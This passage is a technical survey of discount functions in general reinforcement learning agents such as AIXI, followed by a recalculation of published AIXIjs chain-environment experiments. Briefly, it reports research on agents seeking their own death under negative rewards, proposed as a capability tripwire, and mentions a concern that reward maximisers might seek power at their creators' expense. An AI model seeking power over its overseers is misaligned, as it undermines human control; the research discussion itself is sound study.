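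The other condition is that the discount weights are all positive and decrease with time, and that for every $\varepsilon$ the horizon grows more slowly than the agent's age, so that $H_t(\varepsilon)/t \to 0$. The weights must be positive because losses at steps with zero weight don't affect the agent's value. The horizon must be limited because it appears in the regret bound behind the theorem. Let $t_0$ be the step from which the agent's expected value stays within $\varepsilon$ of any rival's. The regret is then at most the sum of three terms: $t_0$ itself, $\varepsilon$ for each step from $t_0$ to $m$, and the horizon $H_m(\varepsilon)$ multiplied by $(1+\varepsilon)/(1-\varepsilon)$. For $m$ equal to one million and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the last term is about 470 steps with $g = 0.99$ and about 9,400 with subgeometric weights. With the weights $1/(t(t+1))$ it is about 100 million,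 which is useless as a limit on what an agent can lose in a million steps.

Geometric weights easily satisfy the condition on the horizon but make recoverability very hard to achieve. Suppose an agent needs 50 steps without reward to return from a bad part of the environment. With $g = 0.99$, it loses up to 39% of its value at any age, so the environment would have to allow faster and faster returns to be recoverable. With subgeometric weights, the agent loses at most 22% on the same journey at age 10,000 and 2.5% at age one million. If the horizon grows without limit, every finite-state environment in which the agent can always get back is recoverable, even if the agent sees the state only partly. Leike and colleagues call these environments weakly communicating.

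The table compares the theorems' requirements for three discount functions. "No" means that the theorem doesn't apply, not that the agent must fail.

| Result | Geometric | Subgeometric | $1/(t(t+1))$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian agent is self-optimising in trap-free MDPs | No | Yes | Yes |
| BayesExp is weakly optimal, if its threshold falls slowly enough | Yes | Yes | No |
| Thompson sampling is optimal in mean | Yes | Yes | Yes |
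| Inq is strongly optimal | Yes | No | No |
| AIQI comes within $\varepsilon$ of the optimum | Yes | No | No |
| Thompson sampling has sublinear regret in all finite weakly communicating environments | No | Yes | No |

Low regret doesn't imply asymptotic optimality. An agent that pulls a worthless arm at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on does so only 20 times in the first million steps. But with geometric weights, its value is at least $1-g$ below the optimum at each of those steps.

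Without recoverability, even AIμ, which knows everything about the environment from the start, can have regret that grows in proportion to time. Suppose it must choose once between a reward of 1 now followed by 0.6 at every later step, and a reward of 0 now followed by 0.7 at every later step. With $g = 0.9$, the first option is worth 0.64 and the second 0.63. AIμ therefore takes the first, and after 1,000 steps it has collected 98.9 less reward than the second would have given.

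### The price of exploring everything

Asymptotic optimality can be a harmful goal in an environment with traps. Suppose the untried arm in the first bandit still gives a reward of 1 forever with probability 0.1, but otherwise destroys the agent, which then gets 0 forever. Trying the arm is worth 0.1 and leaving it alone is worth 0.6, so a Bayesian agent never tries it, whatever its discount function.

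An asymptotically optimal agent must eventually try the unknown arm, because if the arm is good, an agent that never pulls it falls short by 0.4 forever. The agent can't tell whether the arm is good or deadly until it pulls it, so it must also pull the arm when it is deadly. After that, every action is equally bad, so the gap between the agent's value and the best achievable value is zero and the agent counts as optimal. Lattimore and Hutter regard this as an apparently unavoidable consequence of learning in environments where mistakes can be permanent.

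Leike and colleagues see a tension between discounting, which puts the present first, and a standard that concerns only the distant future. They would prefer guarantees for a finite time, but think these are probably impossible in such general environments without further assumptions.

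## Whether a universal agent needs a discount function

Different discount functions suit different learning theorems, and the general theory doesn't determine which one a designer should use. Some researchers have tried to avoid the choice. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, illustrate the difficulty with two agents. One soon earns 0.9 per step. The other explores for 80 steps, earning 0.2 per step on average, and then earns 1.0 per step. After 100 steps the first has collected about 90 and the second 36, but after step 640 the second is ahead. With geometric weights, the second agent has the higher value only if $g$ is above about 0.998. Legg and Hutter wanted a single measure of intelligence, and if the measure contained $g$, the ranking of agents would depend on its value.

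### Rewards with a bounded total

Legg and Hutter leave it to the environment to keep the total reward finite and to set the preference between early and late rewards. They allow only reward-summable environments, in which the total reward can never exceed 1, and define value as the plain expected sum:

$$V^{\pi}_{\mu} = \mathbb{E}^{\pi}_{\mu}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} r_t\right] \le 1$$

In one of their examples, an agent stands at the bottom of a playground slide. Resting at step $t$ earns $2^{-t-4}$. Climbing earns nothing, but the agent then slides at the next step, and sliding at step $t$ earns $2^{-t}$. An agent that always rests collects 1/16 in total, and one that alternates between climbing and sliding collects 1/3. The rewards for resting and sliding halve at every step, so the environment contains a geometric discount with $g = 0.5$.

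Any discount with one fixed weight per time step and a finite total can be built into the environment's rewards. If the environment gives $\gamma_t r_t/\Gamma_1$ instead of $r_t$, the undiscounted sum of rewards equals the original normalised value, so the same policies are optimal. The agent keeps to its plans, because equal weights on all steps are time-consistent. The environment's rewards can also represent preferences that a list of weights can't. For example, a rescue robot's reward for reaching an injured person can fall every minute while its reward for mapping the building stays the same.

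Lattimore and Hutter point out that a designer who drops the discount function loses direct control over how short-sighted the agent is. With geometric weights, the designer can make the agent more patient by raising $g$ from 0.9 to 0.99. Without a discount, the designer has to rewrite the rewards of every task, which is impossible if someone else supplies them.

The condition also excludes any environment that can give a reward of 0.9 at every step forever, including the one with the two agents above. Bringing such an environment into the class requires shrinking its rewards over time, and the schedule for shrinking them is a discount function.

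A bounded total reward doesn't guarantee that an optimal policy exists, either. The button that pays $1 - 1/t$ once satisfies Legg and Hutter's condition but has no optimal policy, so one still needs the stronger, uniform condition that Lattimore and Hutter place on the remaining reward.

### Long-run average reward

Another way to avoid choosing weights is to average the rewards of the first $m$ steps and let $m$ grow:

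$$U_{m} = \frac1m\sum_{t=1}^{m} r_t$$

This treats all steps equally and needs no time scale. Ignoring what a system loses while it learns also seems reasonable if the system will run indefinitely. In the first example, the agent that explores for 80 steps wins because its average approaches 1.0, compared with 0.9.

Hutter compared the limit of this average with the limit of the normalised discounted value $V_k$ as the agent's age $k$ grows. He considered any bounded sequence of rewards and any positive weights that never increase and have a finite total. His main theorem is that if both limits exist, they are equal. Whether they exist depends on the quasi-horizon $\Gamma_k/\gamma_k$:

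- if it grows at least in proportion to age, and the average has a limit, then the discounted value has the same limit;
- if it grows at most in proportion to age, and the discounted value has a limit, then the average has the same limit.

Power weights satisfy both conditions, so with them one limit exists exactly when the other does. Geometric weights satisfy only the second condition, and the weights $1/(t\ln^2 t)$ satisfy only the first. Hutter also proved that neither condition can be weakened, because whenever weights of this kind violate one, some sequence of rewards has one limit but not the other.

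The table shows what happens for three sequences that switch between 1 and 0.

| Rewards | Average | Geometric weights | $1/(t(t+1))$ | $1/(t\ln^2 t)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 1, 0, … | 1/2 | Alternates between $1/(1+g)$ and $g/(1+g)$ | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Runs of length 1, 2, 3, 4, … | 1/2 | Swings between almost 0 and almost 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Runs of length 1, 2, 4, 8, … | Swings between 1/3 and 2/3 | Swings between almost 0 and almost 1 | Swings between 1/3 and 2/3 | 1/2 |

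In the second row, the runs eventually become much longer than a geometric agent's horizon, so the agent expects almost only ones at the start of a run of ones and almost only zeros at the start of a run of zeros. A horizon that grows in proportion to the agent's age covers more and more runs, so the value settles at 1/2. In the third row, the runs grow in proportion to age, so only a horizon that grows faster than that can average over them.

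If the weights sometimes increase, both limits can exist but differ. Hutter's example uses the weights $[2+\cos(\pi\sqrt{2t})]/t^2$, which rise and fall in time with the runs in the second row. The average is still 1/2, but the discounted value approaches $\tfrac12 - \tfrac1{2\pi}$, or about 0.34. The paper gives $\tfrac12 - \tfrac1\pi$, which would be correct if the 2 in the weights were a 1.

These theorems compare two ways of scoring the same rewards in the distant future. They don't imply that average reward and discounting recommend the same policy. In the earlier choice between 1 now followed by 0.6 for ever, and 0 now followed by 0.7 for ever, the two limits equal each other for each option. But the geometric agent with $g = 0.9$ takes the first option, while an agent that maximises average reward takes the second.

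Average reward is a weak criterion because no finite delay affects it. An agent that does nothing for a billion steps and then earns 1 at every step has the same long-run average as one that earns 1 from the start, so the criterion gives an agent no reason to start earning now rather than later. The best policy for a finite lifetime $m$ has a similar problem as $m$ grows, and Hutter comments that "immortal agents are lazy". In the button example, this policy waits until step $m$ to press, so in the limit the agent never presses.

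### Discounting as a chance of death

A designer might instead derive the weights from facts about the world, such as the risk that the agent won't survive to collect its reward. Geometric weights correspond to a constant risk. In continuous time, if the agent's risk of dying per unit of time (its hazard rate) is a constant $\lambda$, it survives for a time $t$ with probability $e^{-\lambda t}$, so $g = e^{-\lambda}$.

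An agent that doesn't know its hazard rate has to average over the possible rates. Sozou showed in 1998 that this can produce hyperbolic weights, a result that *A Computational Analysis of Aberrant Delay Discounting in Psychiatric Disorders* uses to explain why people might discount in this way. If the agent's prior over $\lambda$ is an exponential distribution with mean $\kappa$, its chance of surviving until time $t$ is

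$$\int_0^\infty \frac1\kappa\, e^{-\lambda/\kappa}\, e^{-\lambda t}\,d\lambda = \frac{1}{1+\kappa t}$$

The curve flattens because the high hazard rates matter only for short delays. *Hyperbolic Discounting of the Far-Distant Future* (Anchugina, Ryan and Slinko, 2017) cites the economist Martin Weitzman's general result that someone unsure of the right exponential rate should discount the far future at the lowest possible one. Suppose the hazard rate is equally likely to be 1% or 10% per step. Delaying a reward by one step lowers its weight by about 5%, but after 100 steps each further step lowers it by only 1%, because the agent would be very unlikely to survive that long at the higher rate.

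Hyperbolic weights normally lead to preference reversals, but an agent that reasons correctly about its hazard rate has none. If it is still alive at time $k$, it has evidence that the rate is low. By Bayes' rule its belief is again an exponential distribution, now with mean $\kappa/(1+\kappa k)$. Its chance of surviving from $k$ until $t$ is the ratio of the two original survival probabilities:

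$$\gamma_t^k = \frac{1/(1+\kappa t)}{1/(1+\kappa k)} = \frac{1+\kappa k}{1+\kappa t}$$

These are the weights of age 0 multiplied by $1+\kappa k$, so by the characterisation theorem they are time-consistent. Take the earlier choice between 100 dollars on day 31 and 110 dollars on day 32, with $\kappa = 1$ and time counted from day 1. An agent that has learned from surviving 30 days expects to survive the next day with probability 31/32, so it values the 110 dollars at about 107 and waits as planned, unlike the hyperbolic agent with a fixed $\kappa$. An uncertain hazard rate can therefore explain the shape of hyperbolic weights, but it can't justify a reversal unless the agent ignores the evidence of its own survival.

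The weights $1/(1+\kappa t)$ still have an infinite total, because an exponential prior puts too much probability on rates close to zero. A gamma distribution with shape $\beta$ and scale $\kappa$ gives $1/(1+\kappa t)^\beta$, which has a finite total for $\beta > 1$. If $\kappa = 1$ and the first step is time 0, these are the power weights $t^{-\beta}$ with the first step renumbered as time 1. A power discounter therefore behaves like an agent that faces an unknown but constant risk of death and becomes more far-sighted as it survives.

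The main objection is that fixed weights treat the risk as beyond the agent's control. Suppose an agent receives a reward of 0.5 per step and has a 1% chance of dying after each step. It can give up one step's reward for a repair that lowers this chance to 0.1% from then on. If the risk is part of the environment and the agent doesn't discount, its expected total reward is 50 without the repair and about 500 with it. If the designer has replaced the risk with a discount factor of 0.99, the agent gives up 0.5 for the repair and gains nothing. An agent that can affect its own survival needs the risk in its model of the environment, and also discounting for that risk would count it twice.

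### Missing probability in AIXI's prior

AIXI's prior already includes something that resembles a risk of death, because some of its candidate programs stop producing output. The missing probability of an environment $\nu$ is

$$L_\nu(h_{<t}\,a_t) = 1 - \sum_{e_t}\nu(e_t \mid h_{<t}\,a_t)$$

In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) interpret the missing probability as the probability that the agent dies at step $t$. A policy chooses an action only after a percept, so if no percept arrives, the agent never acts again. They prove that a policy's value stays the same if the missing probability is instead assigned to entering a state that the agent never leaves and where every reward is 0.

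Death therefore always counts as a reward of 0, so an agent's behaviour can depend on whether its other rewards are above or below 0. Subtracting 1 from every reward normally doesn't change what an agent does. But suppose AIμ can either earn 0.3 at every step or take an action that kills it. It chooses to live, because 0.3 is more than 0. After the subtraction, living is worth −0.7 per step and death is still worth 0, so it chooses death. Martin and colleagues prove that AIμ avoids certain immediate death if rewards are non-negative and some action has a positive value, and that it seeks such a death if all rewards are negative. They suggest that negative rewards might serve as a tripwire that makes a system destroy itself once it becomes capable enough, but they acknowledge that a suicidal agent would also be dangerous.

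Missing probability can act as a discount. An environment that loses a share $1-g$ of its probability at every step reduces expected rewards in the same way as geometric weights. But AIXI's class of environments also contains a safe version, in which the remaining probabilities are scaled up to add to 1, and the risky version loses weight to it at each step the agent survives. If the two start with equal weight and the risk is 1% per step, the risky version has 0.7% of their combined weight after 500 steps.

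Martin and colleagues prove that in every computable environment, AIXI's estimate of its chance of dying at the next step goes to zero along its own history, whatever the true risk. The same happens to the agent with an exponential prior over hazard rates. With $\kappa = 1$, it estimates a hazard rate of about 0.2% per step after surviving 500 steps, even if the true rate is 1%, because it can only observe its own survival. But neither agent has to believe that every action is safe. If AIXI always avoids a cliff edge, its survival is no evidence that it could survive a jump.

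AIXI can't rely on missing probability instead of a discount function, because its mixture also gives positive weight to environments where the agent never dies and earns a reward of 1 at every step. Without a discount function, a finite lifetime or a limit on total reward, its expected total reward can be infinite.

### Preferences that no fixed factor fits

The approaches so far replace the discount function or explain where it comes from. Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, asks instead which form of discounting follows from rational preferences. He considers preferences over prospects, where a prospect is a starting state together with a policy, and assumes seven axioms. The first four are standard conditions under which an agent maximises expected utility. The other three require that:

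- the agent is indifferent between policies that would produce the same behaviour;
- it ranks two plans the same way before it takes an action and after it has taken it, but before it sees the result;
- following a plan for more and more steps before switching to another has a utility that approaches that of the plan itself.

From these axioms Pitis derives a form of the Bellman recursion. If the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then follows the policy $\pi$, the utility is

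$$U(s, a\pi) = R(s,a) + \Gamma(s,a)\;\mathbb{E}\bigl[U(s',\pi)\bigr]$$

where $s'$ is the next state and $\Gamma(s,a)$ is a positive discount factor, not a tail sum. The proof is short. The utilities before and after the action rank all later plans the same way, including random mixtures of plans, so one must equal a constant plus a positive multiple of the other. The constant is the reward and the multiple is the discount factor. Nothing in the argument makes the factor the same for every state and action.

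His example is a walker on a cliff with three parallel paths. Staying on the high path forever has utility 50, the middle path 0 and the low path 100. The walker can jump down one level at a time but can't climb.

| Plan | Utility |
|---|---|
| Middle path, jump down at once | 80 |
| Middle path, jump down after one step | 70 |
| High path, jump down twice at once | 70 |
| High path, walk one step, then jump down twice | 60 |

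If a single factor $g$ applied everywhere, a step along the middle path would need a reward of $70 - 80g$, and a step along the high path $60 - 70g$. Dividing each reward by $1-g$ gives the value of staying on that path forever. For every $g$, this makes the middle path worth exactly 10 more than the high path, but the walker values the high path 50 more. The supplement to *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning* gives factors that fit the walker's preferences: 0.5 for a step along the high path, 0.875 for a step along the middle path, and 0.9 for everything else.

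A factor may even exceed 1 in some states, as long as the distant future still counts for less on average. If the walker has a one-in-two chance of slipping off the high path at each step, a factor of 1.5 there causes no problem, because each further step on that path adds only $0.5 \times 1.5 = 0.75$ times as much to the expected utility as the one before.

How much this matters depends on how well the agent optimises. Pitis also proves that for any fixed $g$ below 1, some choice of rewards reproduces the optimal policy and its utility, so a perfect optimiser would lose nothing from a fixed discount factor. But an agent that compared only staying on the high path with staying on the middle path would choose the middle path and get 0 instead of 50.

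The result also assumes that rewards depend only on the current state and action. In general reinforcement learning, rewards may depend on the whole history, which is enough to make a fixed discount factor work in this example. With $g = 0.9$, the environment can give a reward of 25 for the first step on the high path and multiply the reward by 5/9 at each further step, for a discounted total of 50. Pitis has shown that a fixed discount factor and memoryless rewards are too restrictive in combination.

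### Utility functions over whole histories

The most general alternative drops the sum of rewards. In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Cole Wyeth and Hutter let a designer assign a utility $u$ to every possible history, and their version of AIXI maximises expected utility. The discounted sum $\sum_t \gamma_t r_t$ is one such function, but $u$ can also depend on observations and ignore rewards. They are motivated partly by the concern that a reward-maximising agent might seek power at its creators' expense, whatever rewards they gave it. Because the utility function never changes, the agent has no reason to reverse its plans.

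They require the utility function to be continuous, so that for any infinite history and any margin $\varepsilon > 0$, a long enough initial part of that history fixes the utility to within $\varepsilon$. An optimal policy then exists. Continuity rules out the undiscounted button, because however long the agent has waited, the utility can still turn out to be 0 or almost 1. It also rules out long-run average reward, which no initial part of a history affects. Continuity isn't always necessary, since an agent offered a reward of 0.6 for ever or 0.7 for ever can still maximise its average reward.

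If the utility function is continuous and there are finitely many actions and percepts, then for every $\varepsilon$ there is a number of steps, the same for all histories, after which nothing can change the utility by more than $\varepsilon$. This number is a kind of horizon. For normalised geometric weights with $g = 0.99$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, it is 459, the effective horizon at the first step. An agent can therefore do without a list of weights, but the continuity condition that guarantees an optimal policy still requires the distant future to matter less and less.

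A designer can also turn a continuous utility between 0 and 1 into rewards with a bounded total, by giving the agent a reward after each step equal to any increase in the lowest utility that is still possible. These rewards add up to the final utility, apart from a constant. Utility functions over histories and reward-summable environments can therefore express much the same preferences. They differ in whether the designer builds the preferences into the agent or into the signal it receives. In both cases the designer has to specify far more than a discount factor.

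If missing probability means death, the designer must assign a utility to every history that breaks off. As an alternative, Wyeth and Hutter treat it as ignorance about what comes next. The agent considers every way of distributing the missing probability over possible continuations and evaluates each policy by the worst case. For discounted rewards that are never negative and can be 0, both interpretations give the same value, because the worst continuation gives a reward of 0 forever, as death does.

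The interpretations can lead to different choices if 0 isn't a possible reward. In one of their examples, a safe action gives a reward of 1, and a risky action gives 2 but ends the history half the time, before the reward arrives. The reward at step $t$ has weight $2^{-t}$, so always acting safely is worth 1. If the end of the history means death, always taking the risk is worth 2/3, and the agent prefers safety. If it means ignorance, the agent expects at least 1 at every later step, since no lower reward exists. Always taking the risk is then worth 4/3, and the agent prefers it.

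One advantage of the worst-case value is that a program can approximate it from below whenever it can do so for the utility function and the environment's probabilities. With negative rewards, this is generally not true of the value under the death interpretation. But Wyeth and Hutter acknowledge that ignorance doesn't by itself justify assuming the worst. They also know of no strong argument that missing probability tends to coincide with a real chance of death.

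## The AIXIjs experiments on discounting

The theorems on discounting mostly describe agents that plan perfectly, but a program has to plan with limited computing time. In 2017 Lamont and colleagues ran AIμ with three kinds of discount weights in a simulator called AIXIjs. They found that it behaved as the theory predicts with suitable planner settings. The broad pattern fits the theory, but the agent's behaviour changed at different points from those given by an exact calculation.

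### The simulator

AIXIjs is a collection of general reinforcement learning agents and small test environments that runs in a web browser. Aslanides and colleagues built it to make AIXI and related agents more accessible to other AI researchers. A user picks a demonstration, sets values such as the number of steps and the planning depth, and then watches a replay of what the agent did. According to the instructions that come with the code, researchers can also start a batch of runs from the browser's console and download the results as a file.

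Each Bayesian agent in AIXIjs has a model of its environment, a discount function and a planner. AIμ's model is the true environment. The first AIXIjs experiments all used geometric weights with $g = 0.99$. Lamont and colleagues extended AIXIjs to support arbitrary discount functions and used an environment that distinguishes short-sighted agents from far-sighted ones.

AIXIjs has two planners, value iteration and ρUCT. Value iteration applies the Bellman recursion repeatedly until the value of every state stops changing. It needs a finite MDP and geometric discount weights, so it can't be used to compare discount functions. ρUCT, which Joel Veness and colleagues published in 2011 as part of a program that approximates AIXI, works with any environment that can generate percepts and with any discount weights.

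### How ρUCT plans

ρUCT is a Monte Carlo tree search, which means that it estimates the expectimax formula by trying out many possible futures instead of listing them all. Its search tree has two kinds of nodes that alternate. At a decision node the agent chooses an action, and at a chance node the environment returns a percept. These correspond to the maxima and the sums in the expectimax formula.

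The planner builds the tree from samples. Each sample is one simulated future of $D$ steps, where $D$ is the planning depth:

1. The planner copies the environment in its current state and starts at the decision node for the present history.
2. At each decision node it picks an action. If it hasn't yet tried every action there, it picks an untried one at random.
3. The copied environment returns a percept, which leads to the decision node for the longer history.
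4. When the planner reaches a decision node for the first time, it plays on with a simple default policy, such as random actions, until it is $D$ steps ahead.
5. It adds up the discounted rewards and uses the sum to update the average value and the number of visits at each node it passed.

Once the planner has tried every action at a decision node, it picks the action $a$ with the highest score

$$\frac{\hat V(ha)}{D\,(r_{\max}-r_{\min})} + C\sqrt{\frac{\ln T(h)}{T(ha)}}$$

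Here $h$ is the history at that node, $\hat V(ha)$ is the average value of the samples that took action $a$ there, $T(h)$ is the number of visits to the node, and $T(ha)$ is the number of times the planner took $a$ there. The first term favours actions that have done well so far. Dividing by the depth and the range of rewards puts values from different environments on the same scale. The second term is a bonus for actions the planner has rarely tried, and the exploration constant $C$ sets its size. When the samples run out, the agent ignores the bonus and takes the action with the highest average value.

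A low $C$ produces a deep tree that follows a few promising futures a long way, while a high $C$ spreads the samples more evenly, which makes the tree short and bushy and the agent greedier. The right value depends on the size of the rewards. With a depth of 10 and rewards between 0 and 1,000, the planner divides values by 10,000, so an immediate reward of 4 adds only 0.0004 to the score. With $C = 0.01$, the exploration bonus is 0.003 at a node visited 100 times, with the visits split evenly between two actions. After 10,000 visits split the same way, the bonus is still slightly more than 0.0004.

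The search is random, so the same agent can act differently in two runs. With too few samples, it may also act inconsistently for reasons unrelated to its discount function. More samples reduce this error but take longer. Aslanides and colleagues report that a typical gridworld run of 200 steps, with a depth of 6 and 600 samples per decision, took about 10 seconds on a desktop computer. They estimate that planning takes well over 99% of a Bayesian agent's running time.

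### A chain with a distant reward

The test environment is a chain of states in which an agent has two actions. Action 0 gives a small immediate reward and returns the agent to the start of the chain. Action 1 moves the agent one state along the chain and gives no reward, except that the sixth such move in a row gives a large reward and returns the agent to the start. Taking action 0 partway along the chain therefore loses all progress towards the large reward.

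AIXIjs already had a version of this chain, which Aslanides and colleagues adapted from an environment Malcolm Strens published in 2000. Their example rewards are 5 and 100, but Lamont and colleagues set the small reward to 4 and the large one to 1,000. With these rewards, an agent that always goes round the chain earns about 167 per step on average, over 40 times as much as one that always takes the small reward. Lamont and colleagues ran each agent for 200 steps.

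The environment is deterministic and AIμ knows it completely, so neither chance events nor learning can affect the results. Only the discount function and the planner's errors can. Lamont and colleagues used these planner settings:

| Setting | Geometric and hyperbolic weights | Power weights |
|---|---|---|
| Samples per decision | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| Exploration constant $C$ | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| Planning depth | 10 | 7 |

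The power weights needed different settings because $t^{-\beta}$ shrinks as the agent ages, and all values in the tree shrink with it while the exploration bonus stays the same size. With the usual $C$, the bonus would outweigh the values and the agent would act erratically. Lamont and colleagues therefore lowered $C$ and used ten times as many samples, and they reduced the depth to keep the search manageable.

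### Reading the agent's plan from the tree

An agent that always takes the small reward may be short-sighted or may be procrastinating. It earns the same either way, so to distinguish the two, Lamont and colleagues recorded what the agent planned to do as well as what it did.

To find the plan, they start at the top of the finished search tree and repeatedly follow the action with the highest value, then the percept the planner visited most often. In the chain, each action has only one possible percept. The result is a string of digits such as 0111111000, which means that the agent plans to take the small reward once, go round the chain to collect the large reward, and then take three more small rewards.

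In these experiments, an action counts as time-inconsistent if it differs from the action the agent had planned for that step one step earlier. Older plans are ignored. This may miss some reversals, but it avoids many false alarms caused by the limited planning depth.

For example, the best plan for a far-sighted agent at the start of the chain, with a planning depth of 10, is 1111110000. The second large reward is 12 steps away, beyond the planning depth, so the agent can only plan to take small rewards after the first large one. Two steps later, the second large reward comes into view and the plan becomes 1111111111. The agent then goes round the chain again at step 7, although it first planned to take a small reward at that step. This can happen even if its discount function is consistent, because only its view of the future has changed. At each step, however, the agent does what it planned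 one step earlier.

### What Lamont and colleagues found

They varied the geometric factor $g$ from 0.1 to 1.0 in steps of 0.1. Up to 0.4, the agent always took the small reward and collected 792 in total. From 0.6 upwards, it always went round the chain and collected 33,000. At 0.5, it switched between the two. They found no inconsistent actions at any value of $g$, as the theory predicts for geometric weights.

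The far-sighted agents' plans ranged from 1111100000 to 1111111111, exactly the range that a perfect planner of depth 10 would produce. When such a planner is one step into the chain, its horizon includes only one large reward, five steps ahead, and when it is two steps in, its horizon includes two.

With hyperbolic weights, Lamont and colleagues kept the exponent at 1 and varied $\kappa$ from 1.0 to 3.0 in steps of 0.2. At most values the agent was either far-sighted or short-sighted throughout, with no inconsistent actions. At $\kappa = 1.8$ its plan was 0111111000 at each of the 200 steps. It intended to take the small reward once more and then set off, but at the next step it made the same plan again. They counted all 200 actions as inconsistent and described the agent as eternally procrastinating.

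The agent in Lattimore and Hutter's example behaves the same way, always planning to collect a growing reward at the next step. In the AIXIjs experiment, the rewards don't grow, and the agent procrastinates because the small reward is immediate and the large one is delayed.

Lamont and colleagues used a single exponent for power weights, $\beta = 1.01$. The agent took the small reward for about 100 steps, then began going round the chain, at first pausing between circuits to take small rewards. The pauses became shorter until it went round without stopping. Its total reward was 15,412, and none of its actions were inconsistent. On their conference poster, they attribute the change directly to the growing effective horizon.

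The total of 15,412 can only be made up of 15 large rewards and 103 small ones. The completed trips round the chain took 90 steps and the small rewards took 103, so the other 7 of the 200 steps earned nothing and were not part of a completed trip.

### Two opposite accounts of κ

The published accounts of the hyperbolic experiment contradict each other. In the full paper, Lamont and colleagues write that the agent was short-sighted for $\kappa \le 1.8$ and far-sighted for $\kappa > 1.8$. In the short abstract for the 2017 AAMAS conference, they write that it was far-sighted for $\kappa < 1.8$ and short-sighted for $\kappa \ge 1.8$.

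The theory agrees with the abstract, since a larger $\kappa$ makes an agent more short-sighted. When the agent is at the start of the chain, the large reward has a weight of 1/6 if $\kappa = 1$ and 1/16 if $\kappa = 3$. The full paper also gives two different plans for $\kappa = 1.8$, one with only small rewards and one that includes the large reward. The inequality signs in the full paper are probably reversed.

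### What a perfect planner would do

An exact calculation is easy in this environment. With two actions and a depth of 10, there are $2^{10}$, or 1,024, possible plans, fewer than the 10,000 samples the search used for each decision. At a depth of 7, there are 128 plans, and the search used 100,000 samples. The exact figures below are new calculations from the weights and rewards in the paper by Lamont and colleagues, not results from the paper itself.

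**Geometric weights.** An agent at the start of the chain that sets off at once gets the large reward at its sixth action, five steps from now. If it stays, it gets six small rewards over the same period. Afterwards it can take small rewards in either case. Setting off is better if

$$1000\,g^5 > 4\,(1+g+g^2+g^3+g^4+g^5)$$

The two sides are equal at $g \approx 0.36$. An agent that looked infinitely far ahead would switch at the same value, because it would face the same comparison on every trip. The table shows the values of the two plans over ten steps.

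| $g$ | Set off now | Only small rewards | Published behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2.4 | 5.7 | Short-sighted |
| 0.4 | 10.3 | 6.7 | Short-sighted |
| 0.5 | 31.4 | 8.0 | Switches between the two |
| 0.6 | 78.2 | 9.9 | Far-sighted |

The published results match the exact ones except at $g = 0.4$ and $g = 0.5$. Lamont and colleagues suggest that the agent was erratic at $g = 0.5$ because the two policies had almost the same value and the search couldn't distinguish them. But by the printed formulas, setting off is worth almost four times as much as the other policy.

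At $g = 1$, the other end of their range, five plans really do tie. Without discounting, an agent with a depth of 10 can collect one large reward and four small ones, worth 1,016 in total, whether it sets off now or up to four steps later. A planner that broke such ties by waiting would never set off, like the constant-horizon agent that never collects. The published agent did set off, so its search must have broken the tie in favour of leaving early.

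**Hyperbolic weights.** Here the agent may also prefer to wait for one step and then set off. Waiting earns a small reward now, but it delays the large reward by a step and uses up one step in which the agent could have taken a small reward later. With exponent 1, waiting is better than setting off if

$$4\left(1-\frac{1}{1+6\kappa}\right) > 1000\left(\frac{1}{1+5\kappa}-\frac{1}{1+6\kappa}\right)$$

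Multiplying out and cancelling gives

$$24\,(1+5\kappa) > 1000, \quad\text{that is,}\quad \kappa > 8.13$$

Procrastination should therefore begin at about $\kappa = 8$, not 1.8. Every value Lamont and colleagues tried, from 1.0 to 3.0, should have produced a far-sighted agent.

| $\kappa$ | Set off now | Wait one step, then set off | Only small rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 168.6 | 148.2 | 11.7 |
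| 1.8 | 101.1 | 89.5 | 8.9 |
| 3.0 | 63.2 | 57.1 | 7.2 |
| 9.0 | 22.0 | 22.3 | 5.2 |

The published runs include an agent that plans to take only small rewards, which a perfect planner with these weights would never do, however large $\kappa$ is. When $\kappa$ is very large, the weight of a reward $d$ steps away is close to $1/(\kappa d)$. A large reward six steps away is then worth about $167/\kappa$, while six small rewards over the next six steps are worth only about $10/\kappa$ in total. A perfect planner would therefore still prefer the large reward among future ones, even though it gives the present so much weight that it always takes the small reward now. It would go round the chain for $\kappa$ below 8.13 and procrastinate for ever above that.

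With power weights and $\beta = 1.01$, the large reward has a weight of about 0.16 at step 1. Over the seven steps of the planning depth, starting round the chain is worth 164 and taking only small rewards is worth 10. The agent should therefore go round the chain from the first step and collect a reward of 33,000. This fits the effective horizon for this exponent, which is very long even at age 1.

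$\beta$ would have to be about 103 for the switch to come at step 100. A perfect planner would also switch only once. The ratio between one weight and the next rises steadily towards 1 as the agent ages, so once setting off is worthwhile, it remains so. The period in which the published agent went back and forth doesn't follow from the discount function.

### Possible causes of the differences

Lamont and colleagues report using commit 3911d73 of the code for the hyperbolic runs, but it is unclear from the published accounts what caused the differences. None of the several possible explanations accounts for all of them.

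The first possible cause is the search. The small reward appears in the tree immediately, but the planner finds the large one only after choosing action 1 six times in a row, which happens in one of 64 random attempts. Suppose $g = 0.5$ and the planner acts at random after its first move. The average value is then about 3 if it starts with action 1 and about 6 if it starts with action 0, although the best plan begins with action 1. A search that hasn't yet corrected these early estimates would look too short-sighted, as the geometric agent did at 0.4 and 0.5. Lamont and colleagues also warn that reproducing the hyperbolic results in later versions of AIXIjs may require different search settings, so the results seem to be sensitive to them.

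The power agent doesn't fit this explanation well. From step 2 onwards, even random play after the first move favours setting off. The search should also become less reliable as the agent ages, because the weights shrink. The large reward adds 0.023 to the score at the first step but only 0.0013 at step 100, while $C$ stays the same. The agent should therefore make good decisions at first and erratic ones later, but the reverse happened.

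The planner also keeps part of its tree from one step to the next. Aslanides and colleagues designed it to discard the tree only when the agent has learned something new about its environment. AIμ never learns, so by this rule it always keeps the part of the tree below the action it took. The values in that part were computed with the previous step's weights. This doesn't matter if each time step has one fixed weight, but with hyperbolic weights the tree would mix old and new preferences. At $\kappa = 1$, for instance, some samples would weight a reward five steps away by 1/7 instead of 1/6. This could hide inconsistency or change when it begins, but it can't explain the power agent's behavior, because that agent's weights are fixed.

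An error in counting steps is another possibility, and the paper has several signs of one:

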